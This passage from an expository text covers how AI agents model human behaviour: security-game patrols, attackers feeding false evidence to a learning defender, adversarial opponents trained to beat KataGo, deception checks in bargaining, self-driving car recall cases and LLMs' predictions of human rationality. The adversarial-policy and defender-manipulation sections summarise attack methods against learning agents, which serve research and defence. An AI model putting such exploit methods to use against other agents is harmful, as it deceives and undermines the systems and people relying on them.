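Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that does not predict how often people make mistakes. It starts from the attacker's best target and limits what the defender can lose if the attacker picks another one:

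defender's extra loss ≤ m × attacker's own loss

The designer chooses m. At m = 0, MATCH gives the same guarantee as maximin, and at a very large m it gives the patrol for a rational attacker. Its purpose is similar to that of the restricted Nash response in poker, but the limit depends on how much the attacker sacrifices. For the two storerooms, the methods give these patrols:

| Patrol designed for | Time guarding electronics | Owner's result if thief picks electronics | Owner's result if thief picks records | Average if thief follows quantal response |
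|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational thief | 50% | 0 | −4.50 | −2.25 |
| MATCH with m = 1 | 32% | −0.36 | −2.52 | −0.71 |
| Quantal response | 24% | −0.52 | −1.64 | −0.62 |
| Worst case (maximin) | 15% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under the MATCH patrol, a thief who picks the records gives up 2.16, and the owner loses an extra 2.16. The quantal-response patrol does best if thieves follow the quantal-response rule with a rationality setting of 0.76, which researchers had estimated from earlier players. MATCH doesn't need that estimate, but it allows a larger loss on the records because the thief would also lose by choosing them.

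Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in 104 sets of payoffs, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. In the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42, quantal response did significantly better in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. Quantal response seems to have done worse because it predicted people badly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets, and even in the other 17 it beat MATCH only three times.

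MATCH's earlier wins could have come from a poor estimate of how rational people are, so Pita and colleagues estimated it again, separately for each of 15 sets of payoffs. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that a value measured in one setting can't be relied on in another. With the new values, MATCH still did significantly better in 8 sets and drew in the other 7. However, all 15 came from the 42 sets that MATCH had already won, so the comparison was probably biased in its favor.

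### A better model of the average attacker

A year later, a different model of the average attacker reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice but replaced expected value with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × (chance of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty)

A rational person would give the reward less weight when a guard is likely to be there, but combining the three this way may still describe someone who uses a quick rule of thumb. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from the choices of 33 people in ten games. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points therefore puts people off as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points, on a scale where the highest reward is 10. The model's predictions passed the statistical test for 51 of the 100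 sets of payoffs from the MATCH study, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

They then compared patrols based on the new model with MATCH. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each row below covers 22 sets of payoffs and counts only statistically significant wins:

| Attackers and version of MATCH | Fitted model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
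| Online workers, 8 targets, improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The fitted model's lead shrank when the attackers or the game differed from those in its data. The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, and they chose somewhat more rationally than the online workers. Although the model's weights came entirely from online workers, it still did better than MATCH against the experts more often than it did worse. In the larger game, fitting the weights to 388 new choices restored most of the lead.

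The improved version of MATCH measured the attacker's loss with the same weighted score and used the fitted model to help choose m. Its results were close to the fitted model's, so the original gap came largely from how well each method described people. A designer with good data on the relevant attackers can combine the two methods and still limit the defender's loss. When the data are poor, the first study's results favour MATCH.

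The players in both studies saw the patrol and chose a gate, but they were not full adversaries because they had no reason to mislead the defender about their preferences.

### Many kinds of attacker

The weights also differ from person to person. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) estimated them separately for about 760 people who had each played 25 to 30 games. Compared with a single model for everyone, the individual models assigned a probability 1.7 times as high, on average, to the target a person picked, measured on choices not used for fitting.

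The practical problem was how to schedule ranger patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, where some villagers tell poachers when the rangers leave and where they are going. Since rangers rarely know which poacher they will face, the method treats the weights ω as a draw from a normal distribution f(ω) and chooses the patrol x with the highest average result:

∫ U(x | ω) f(ω) dω

No single set of weights would predict the poachers' average choices for every possible patrol, just as a mean β mispredicted the drivers at a junction.

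The distribution is hard to estimate because most of the evidence is anonymous. A snare shows where somebody set a trap but not who set it, while a captured poacher may confess to a series of them. The method estimates the distribution from the confessions, then adjusts it to match where rangers found snares. In simulations with 50 crimes and three captures a round, this came closer to the best possible patrol than using either kind of evidence alone, and all three approaches did much better than maximin. However, the simulated poachers came from the kind of distribution that the method assumes. The method also treats the snares that rangers find as representative, so if rangers find more snares where they patrol more, areas they seldom visit will look safer than they are.

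The poachers in this model also respond only to the current patrol. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) criticises earlier models of repeated attacks for leaving out how attackers adapt to their own successes and failures.

### Teaching the defender the wrong lesson

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can supply false evidence. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies attackers who consistently act like another type of attacker, so that the defender learns the best patrol against the wrong type. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) shows that attackers often do best by imitating someone whose gains are exactly the defender's losses, which leads the defender to learn the maximin patrol.

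In the storeroom example, such an imitated thief would value the records at 10 and the electronics at 1. The owner therefore moves the guard to the records, leaving the electronics covered only 15% of the time. With that patrol, the imitated thief would find the two rooms equally attractive, so the real thief can raid the electronics every time without revealing the pretence. Each raid is worth 3.5 to the thief on average, compared with 0 under the patrol the owner would use against a rational thief. More data would not help the owner, because every raid is consistent with the false type.

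The deception takes away the benefit of having a model, but the owner's loss in this example stays at 0.69 per raid because that is the most the maximin patrol can lose. A defender can also plan for deception. In randomly generated games, the countermeasures in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* gave the defender significantly better results than ignoring the possibility of manipulation.

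An adversary using these tricks doesn't have to guess which type to imitate. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that, in various learning settings, the follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal false payoffs.

### Opponents trained to beat one agent

A program can also search for an agent's weaknesses by playing against it many times. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) did this with simulated robots that wrestle or try to get past each other. The trained opponents often won by moving in strange ways that made the other robot stumble, without being good at the task. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) trained an opponent that won nearly every game against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent led KataGo into serious blunders but lost to human amateurs.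 Human experts learned its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program, mostly with variations on those attacks.

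The robots and KataGo learned from self-play rather than from a model of an average human, so these results don't measure how exploitable a human model is. They show that an excellent record against ordinary opponents is little evidence of how an agent will perform against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. An attacker might need less searching to fool an agent built on average human behaviour, since anyone can observe how people usually behave, but none of these experiments tested that.

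### Noticing deception without understanding it

A level-k agent models its opponents using a list of types, none of which reasons further than the agent does. An opponent who reasons further can predict the agent's conclusions and act to change them. The agent cannot model this opponent correctly because every type on its list is wrong.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two want to keep as much as possible but will raise their offers if the receiver refuses. Refusing a random sender is pointless, so a receiver who believes they face one accepts any offer.

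A sender who reasons one step further exploits this by opening with a generous offer. A self-interested sender would rarely do that, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts the offers sharply, but the receiver's belief hardly changes, because a random sender is equally likely to make any series of offers.

But the total can still look wrong. Suppose the sender offers 10% six times in a row. If a random sender chooses among 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, this series is as likely as any other series of six, but a total this low would occur only about once in 1,900 games.

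Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks of this kind. The first simulates 200 series of rewards for each type of sender and tests whether the receiver's actual total falls within the usual range. The second compresses the series of offers, as a computer compresses a file, and compares how much it shrinks with how much simulated series do, since repetitive offers compress more than random ones. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver stops using the model and refuses every further offer. Like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, these checks can reject every hypothesis on the list without a better one to replace them.

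The deceptive sender knows how the checks work and can predict when they will raise the alarm. To avoid that, the sender has to vary the offers and make some of them higher. The threat of refusal works by making deception unprofitable, even when this also reduces the receiver's income. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's total income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against a sender willing to keep only a small share, the best settings raised the receiver's income from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round. But against one who needed to keep more than half, all but the loosest settings left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the alarm ended the bargaining.

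False alarms were common. With the loosest settings, the receiver wrongly accused a truly random sender in just under half of games, and its income from such senders fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. With the strictest settings, it accused nearly all of them. If one partner in 100 were deceptive and the receiver caught every deceiver but also accused 40% of the others, only about one accusation in 40 would be correct.

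Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game in which only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies. That player can bluff about the table, but an opponent who reasons one step further sees through the bluff and wins 2 points a round. If the bluffer checks for unusual behaviour, it detects that something is wrong and switches to the safest policy, and both players then get 0. This policy limits the bluffer's loss without ending the game, so triggering the check does much less harm here than in the bargaining game.

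All the players in these tests were programs, and the receiver's model was wrong only in leaving out deeper reasoners. With real people, an inaccurate model of honest behaviour would also trigger the alarm. An opponent who imitates a known type closely enough would never trigger it, although the checks on income limit how much such an opponent can take. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence. The refund agent, for example, could send a doubtful request to a staff member, so that an honest customer would face a short delay rather than lose the refund.

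## Failures in road traffic

Self-driving cars leave a better public record of their mistakes than most AI agents. When a company in the United States corrects a safety defect in its cars, it files a recall report with the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, even if the correction is only a software update. In some of these reports, the company explains what the software predicted. Companies have an interest in presenting a defect as rare, however.

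### Google's car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, Google's car was about to turn right from the right-hand lane of a boulevard in Mountain View, California. Sandbags around a drain blocked its way, so it had to move left within the lane. According to the accident report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Passenger bus teaches Google robot car a lesson*, the car let a few vehicles pass, then moved out as a bus approached from behind. DW reported that the car was travelling at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph. The car's left front corner struck the side of the bus, but nobody was hurt.

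The software had predicted that the bus would slow down. Google responded by lowering the software's estimate of how likely large vehicles are to yield, which implies that the prediction was accurate for the average driver but wrong for the bus driver. But Google also suggested that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put. A car driver might have expected the same of a vehicle waiting beside a pile of sandbags, and then the estimate would have been too high for all drivers in that situation. A single collision can't show which explanation is right.

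The human test driver saw the bus in the mirror but, like the software, expected it to slow or stop, and did not take over. Google cited this as a sign that the misunderstanding was ordinary. The case also shows a weakness of human supervision, since a supervisor who shares the agent's expectations has no reason to step in when they are wrong.

Chris Urmson, who led the project, told reporters that the car had some momentum when the bus failed to slow. But a car travelling at 2 mph and braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 10 centimetres, or about half a metre if it takes half a second to respond. The front of the bus had passed when the car touched its side, so the car probably took too long to revise its first prediction.

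### Cruise's left turn

In June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes an oncoming car travelling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right into its path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. Instead, the other car left the lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. The police put most of the fault on the other driver.

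Most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right, so the prediction was accurate on average, but this driver broke the rules. The driver's speed was evidence against a turn. At 40 mph, a right turn with a radius of 10 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², over three times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to brake hard before turning, so every moment without braking made a turn less likely.

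A better prediction might not have changed what the Cruise car did once it was in the junction. Suppose a head-on collision counts as a loss of 100, being hit from behind counts as a loss of 20, and the other car turns right with probability q. Braking then has an expected loss of 20(1 − q), and carrying on has an expected loss of 100q. Braking is better whenever q is above 1/6, so it would have been the right choice even if the predicted chance of a turn had been only 20%. Cruise similarly argued that its car faced two risks and took the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. This argument justifies only the braking, because a car that had allowed for a speeding driver going straight on could have waited before it began to turn.

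Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove. On 6 July it released new software with better predictions and concluded that this version would have avoided the collision. The company counted one such event in over 123,560 driverless left turns, though a single event gives only a rough idea of the true rate. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an earlier version of the filing, adds that NHTSA had suggested reporting the matter as a recall.

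### A towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck was also driving straight in a turning lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), one of the company's driverless cars came up from behind and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

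Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move, but does not say what path the software expected. One plausible explanation is that the software expected the pickup to go where its body or wheels were pointing, as nearly every vehicle does, when a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it. If that is what happened, the model was misspecified, because a model of how drivers steer cannot describe a vehicle that nobody is steering.

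The second collision shows a particular risk of using identical copies. If two human drivers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging the pickup, and their mistakes were independent, both would misjudge it one time in a million. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. A warning sent to the fleet within minutes of the first collision could have prevented the second. Waymo began updating its 444 affected cars nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January.

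### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to slow or stop for a bus and then drive on before the arm had gone back in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way. There were no collisions, but Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect.

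Unlike the collision with the towed pickup, this error occurred in a routine situation. The prediction was wrong often enough to raise the rate at which cars passed school buses, and Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating that increase. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused the problem before, but a change to the predictor made it unsafe. Testing only the new predictor's average accuracy could easily have missed this.

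Waymo's update, which did not depend on perfect predictions, changed the cars' priorities so that clearing the way no longer outranked staying still for a school bus. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA was examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The wrong prediction was therefore probably not the only reason Waymo cars passed school buses.

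### Police and closed lanes

In a rolling roadblock, patrol cars slow or hold the traffic behind them while crews clear a hazard ahead. California officers set one up on Interstate 280 in early November 2026 to remove debris. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a video in which a driverless Waymo edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates. A patrol car swerves into the gap, and the Waymo returns to the waiting traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo also drove briefly onto the shoulder.

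Neither account includes the software's predictions. If the software predicted that the patrol cars would stay slow or stationary, it was right, and drivers normally overtake a slow vehicle when there is room. The car failed to recognise that the police had closed the road to everyone behind them, so this was mainly a failure to understand the scene. Prediction may have mattered too, since the officers moved in response to the Waymo. A model that treated patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic would not predict that an officer would swerve to block the way.

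In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first rolling roadblock but staying behind it, because an officer swerving across the lanes with lights on was clearly not inviting anyone to pass. Hogan had no experience of how drivers usually behave at roadblocks and worked out what to do from the officer's goal.

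Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed these events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zones and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, rather than to wrong predictions of what people would do. It updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving, but Rivers reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

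None of those 11 caused a collision, but California still banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. It also recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, and was still working on a software fix at the end of November.

A second recall on the same day concerned police hand signals. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer at an intersection and something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Because of the defect, a car could stop for an officer's signal but fail to stay stopped. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November.

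A crash in Austin in May 2026 may have led to this recall, although its description in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) does not mention a hidden officer. Police were directing traffic at an intersection. The Waymo stopped, waited for the crossing traffic to clear and pulled out. Another car then entered on an officer's instruction. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars collided.

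The recall describes a failure to follow a rule, because an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. In the Austin crash, that failure may have led the Waymo to wrongly predict what the other driver would do. An intersection that has just cleared usually stays clear for a moment, but not if an officer is about to send more cars through. The Waymo needed to keep track of the officer's instructions to other drivers as well as to itself.

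Deputy Chief Jones of the San Francisco police told the Police Executive Research Forum that self-driving cars have "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control", and that a Waymo has no outside voice link an officer could use to talk to it.

### Crash rates

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The company estimates from data to the end of 2025 that they have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports these estimates and reviews 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's driverless cars probably covered more than 100 million miles in that time.

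| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Most of these crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The figures make it implausible that Waymo's predictions of people are generally poor, but they leave out dangerous behaviour that did not end in a crash, as in the school-bus citations and the closed-lane incidents.

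When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious. In October 2025, a car that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles steered around it safely. The next, an SUV, hit a pickup in the neighbouring lane, and the pickup crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Agents often stop by default when they are unsure, but stopping here was safe only if every driver coming up the ramp reacted well. If 95% of drivers react well, the chance that 20 in a row will is 36%.

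In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit was 40 feet away. Under constant braking, the braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. Since 15² (225) is less than 17² − 6² (253), a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked equally hard over the same distance. Children near a school gate are more likely than the average pedestrian to run into the road, so there was reason to drive more slowly even before this child was visible. Federal investigators are still examining the crash, and it is not yet known what the software predicted.

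### Models of different drivers

An agent can improve on a single average by modeling drivers by occupation, but "professional" is too broad a category. *Discrepancy analysis of driving performance of taxi drivers and non-professional drivers for red-light running violation and crash avoidance at intersections* (Wu, Yan and Radwan, 2016) reports a driving-simulator study in which taxi drivers were more likely than non-professional drivers to run a red light but had fewer crashes when a collision threatened. Taxi drivers tended to steer away from the danger, while the other drivers braked more sharply. A model that rated professionals simply as safer or as more aggressive would mispredict some of this behavior. The difference also depends on the job, so these results are little help in predicting whether a bus driver will yield.

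Other models describe how drivers reason. In *Game Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Control Systems* (2018), Li, Oyler and colleagues filled a traffic simulator with level-k drivers. Level-0 drivers follow a simple fixed rule, and drivers at each higher level follow a policy trained by reinforcement learning to do well in traffic made up of drivers one level below. Li and colleagues used this traffic to compare two control systems for self-driving cars and to tune one of them. The approach avoids surrounding a car with copies of one average driver, but how far a good result can be trusted depends on the simulator's mix of levels.

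The designer's choice of rule for level-0 drivers decides which higher level is aggressive, so a higher level doesn't mean a better or more considerate driver. If level-0 drivers never give way, level-1 drivers expect this and give way, while level-2 drivers expect others to give way and push in. If level-0 drivers always give way, levels 1 and 2 swap behaviour. An average level of 1.5 would describe neither level-1 nor level-2 drivers.

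Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, model how much drivers care about each other. They use social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses a person's preferences as an angle φ:

value = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other person's reward)

An angle represents how a driver weighs their own reward against another person's. At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. The car estimates the angle from how someone drives, then predicts how drivers with those preferences would respond to one another. In tests on recordings of real motorway traffic, including the angle reduced errors in predicted paths by 25%.

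Suppose a driver loses 1 by letting a car merge, and the other driver gains 2. Yielding is worthwhile if 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which means an angle above 27°, so a driver at 45° yields but a selfish driver keeps going. If a bus driver with a tight timetable loses 3 by yielding, the angle must be above 56°, so a bus driver at 45° keeps going. A model that assumed a loss of 1 would classify this bus driver as selfish, and might wrongly predict that they would refuse to yield even when they would lose almost nothing. The angle is informative only if the rewards in the model are roughly right, which is also true of β in the noisy-rational rule.

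The 25% improvement is also an average over paths. It doesn't measure how often a car would have made a different decision, or how well the method handles drivers unlike those in the recordings.

### Bounds instead of averages

A car can also plan for a range of behaviour without predicting where in that range a driver will fall. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out such an approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It gives the smallest safe gap behind another car as

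d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most c. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

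Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². The rear car travels 10 + 0.25 metres while it responds and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. If the front car also brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 50 metres, so the gap must be 15.4 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in only 25 metres:

| Hardest braking allowed for in the front car | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour in one lane |
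|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 0.8 | 3,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 | 1,900 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 | 1,600 |

The last column is calculated as if every car were 5 metres long and kept the required gap. Allowing for harder braking more than halves the number of cars the lane can carry.

Using the average braking rate here would give a gap that is too short when the car in front brakes hard. If 90% of drivers brake at 4 m/s² in an emergency and 10% at 8 m/s², the mean is 4.4 m/s², and the formula gives a gap of 19.9 metres. In the formula's worst case, a car that kept this gap would hit the back of a hard-braking car at 12.8 m/s, or 29 mph. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.8 metres would be enough, but braking that hard might lead to a collision with the car behind it.

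The bounds have to cover behaviour that can reasonably be expected of other drivers, but not everything physically possible. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider, such as how fast they may drive, how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. It doesn't set values for these assumptions, so developers have to justify their own with data about the places where their cars drive.

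Suitable bounds might have prevented some of the collisions. Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety principle that "right of way is given, not taken", Google's car would have waited until the bus was clearly giving way. Cruise's car would have delayed its turn if its bounds had allowed for a driver who was 15 mph over the limit and ignored the lane markings. Bounds based on the assumption that everyone obeys the markings would have had the same weakness as the prediction. Bounds could have helped with the towed pickup only if they were suited to a vehicle under tow.

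Other drivers can also make a bound hard to maintain. In Alhuraish and colleagues' recordings, drivers who cut in ahead of Waymo cars left a median gap about half the smallest one in the table, although many of those cars may have been travelling more slowly than 20 m/s, and a front car that is pulling away needs less room behind it. After a close cut-in, a car that follows the formula has to drop back, which opens a space for another driver to cut in. A bound on other people's movements also doesn't help a car that fails to recognise a closed lane.

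### Reference drivers

Models of human drivers can also be used to judge how well a self-driving car drives. In 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with researchers at TU Delft, a Dutch university. ReD simulates how a careful and competent person would try to avoid a crash. It updates its beliefs as a situation develops, accounts for uncertainty about other people's intentions, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo compares its cars' responses with ReD's. An earlier model, NIEON, mainly estimated when a sober driver who was watching the danger would react.

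*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes how Waymo uses a reference driver of the earlier kind. The tests simulate conflicts that other road users cause and that require urgent evasive action, and the reference driver's results help set the standard the car must meet. Waymo's crash rates instead compare its cars with real human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A car could crash much less often than those drivers and still have some collisions that a careful person would avoid.

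A reference driver represents how someone ought to respond, so it would poorly predict how other drivers actually respond. Suppose a self-driving car brakes to a stop from 20 m/s with another car 25 metres behind it, moving at the same speed and able to brake equally hard. The following driver uses up 20 metres of the gap for every second they take to respond. A careful driver who responds in one second stops with 5 metres to spare, but one who looks at a phone for two seconds before responding would need a 40-metre gap and so would hit the car. If the self-driving car expected everyone to respond like the reference driver, it would brake too readily when someone was close behind.

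Waymo suggests that ReD could be extended to model other road users' behaviour more widely. To do that, it would also have to represent inattentive, impaired and reckless drivers in realistic proportions.

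## Failures in language-model agents

Language models learn their expectations of people from text, and researchers have to infer those expectations from what the models predict and do. In tests, the models often expect people to calculate more carefully than people actually do. When the models simulate many people, the simulated people are also too alike.

### How far models expect people to reason

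The number-guessing game is a useful test because the best guess depends on how far the other players reason. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) replayed 16 versions of the game from five earlier studies of people. It used five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of players and a description of the opponents, such as first-year economics students, a conference audience or people experiencing anger. Each model was also told that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills and education. Each model played every version 50 times and never saw any results.

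According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a press release about the study, models often play "too smart" and lose. The paper doesn't test whether they lose. It compares average guesses, and the models usually guessed lower than people had. But the winning number is also lower than the average guess, so a low guess may be a good one. The best reply is roughly the average human guess multiplied by the target fraction:

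| Opponents and target | Average human guess | Best reply | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
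| Conference audience, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash three times out of four, which fits the claim that models overestimate people. GPT-4o guessed too high three times out of four. Its guess of 20.4 in the first row would be right if the students averaged 41, which implies less reasoning than the students showed. Claude Sonnet 4 came within 3 points of the best reply in three rows. All of these guesses are harder to interpret because the prompt told the models that they had the same skills as the students, so they may have been imitating a student instead of predicting the others' guesses.

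All five models changed their guesses in the expected direction when the opponents changed, but not always by the right amount. The best reply is 6.9 points lower against the conference audience than against the first-year students. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lowered their guesses by 5 to 6 points, GPT-4o mini by only 2, and the other two by more than 15. When the target was half the average guess and the opponents were people who do well on a short test of careful thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.1 on average. That can be right only if nearly everyone in the group guesses 0, which rarely happens in human groups.

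The adjustments also depended on wording. Against angry opponents, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 25 with the original prompt, 20 with a prompt that substituted synonyms, and 39 with one that described the game as a television show. So a designer who describes the user in a prompt can't assume that the model's predictions will stay the same when the wording changes.

In the two-player version, the lower number always wins, so a player doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice. No model gave this argument in any answer, and their average choices against first-year students ranged from 19 to 26. This is a failure to understand the game, and predicting people more accurately would not correct it.

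### Expecting people to maximise

Choices between gambles give a more direct test, because researchers can ask a model what other people will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 such choices, each made by at least 15 people. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

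When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step raised the predictions' correlation with the rule from 0.41 to 0.93, but raised their correlation with people's actual choices only from 0.60 to 0.64.

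The predictions were also all-or-nothing. If 60% of people take the better gamble and the model predicts that everybody will, it is wrong by 40 percentage points, about the typical error of both models. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second test, the models and a group of people inferred what somebody wanted from that person's choice. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the people's, because both treated the choice as rational. A developer may therefore find a model's explanation of a user's behaviour convincing even when it is wrong.

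Later work suggests that training models to reason makes their own choices more rational. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of a matched group of people. Reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models which think before answering maximise expected gains unless the instructions steer them away from doing so. Neither result shows what these models predict about others, but both suggest that designers who simulate people by asking a model to answer as a person may get choices that are more rational than people's.

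### Too little variety

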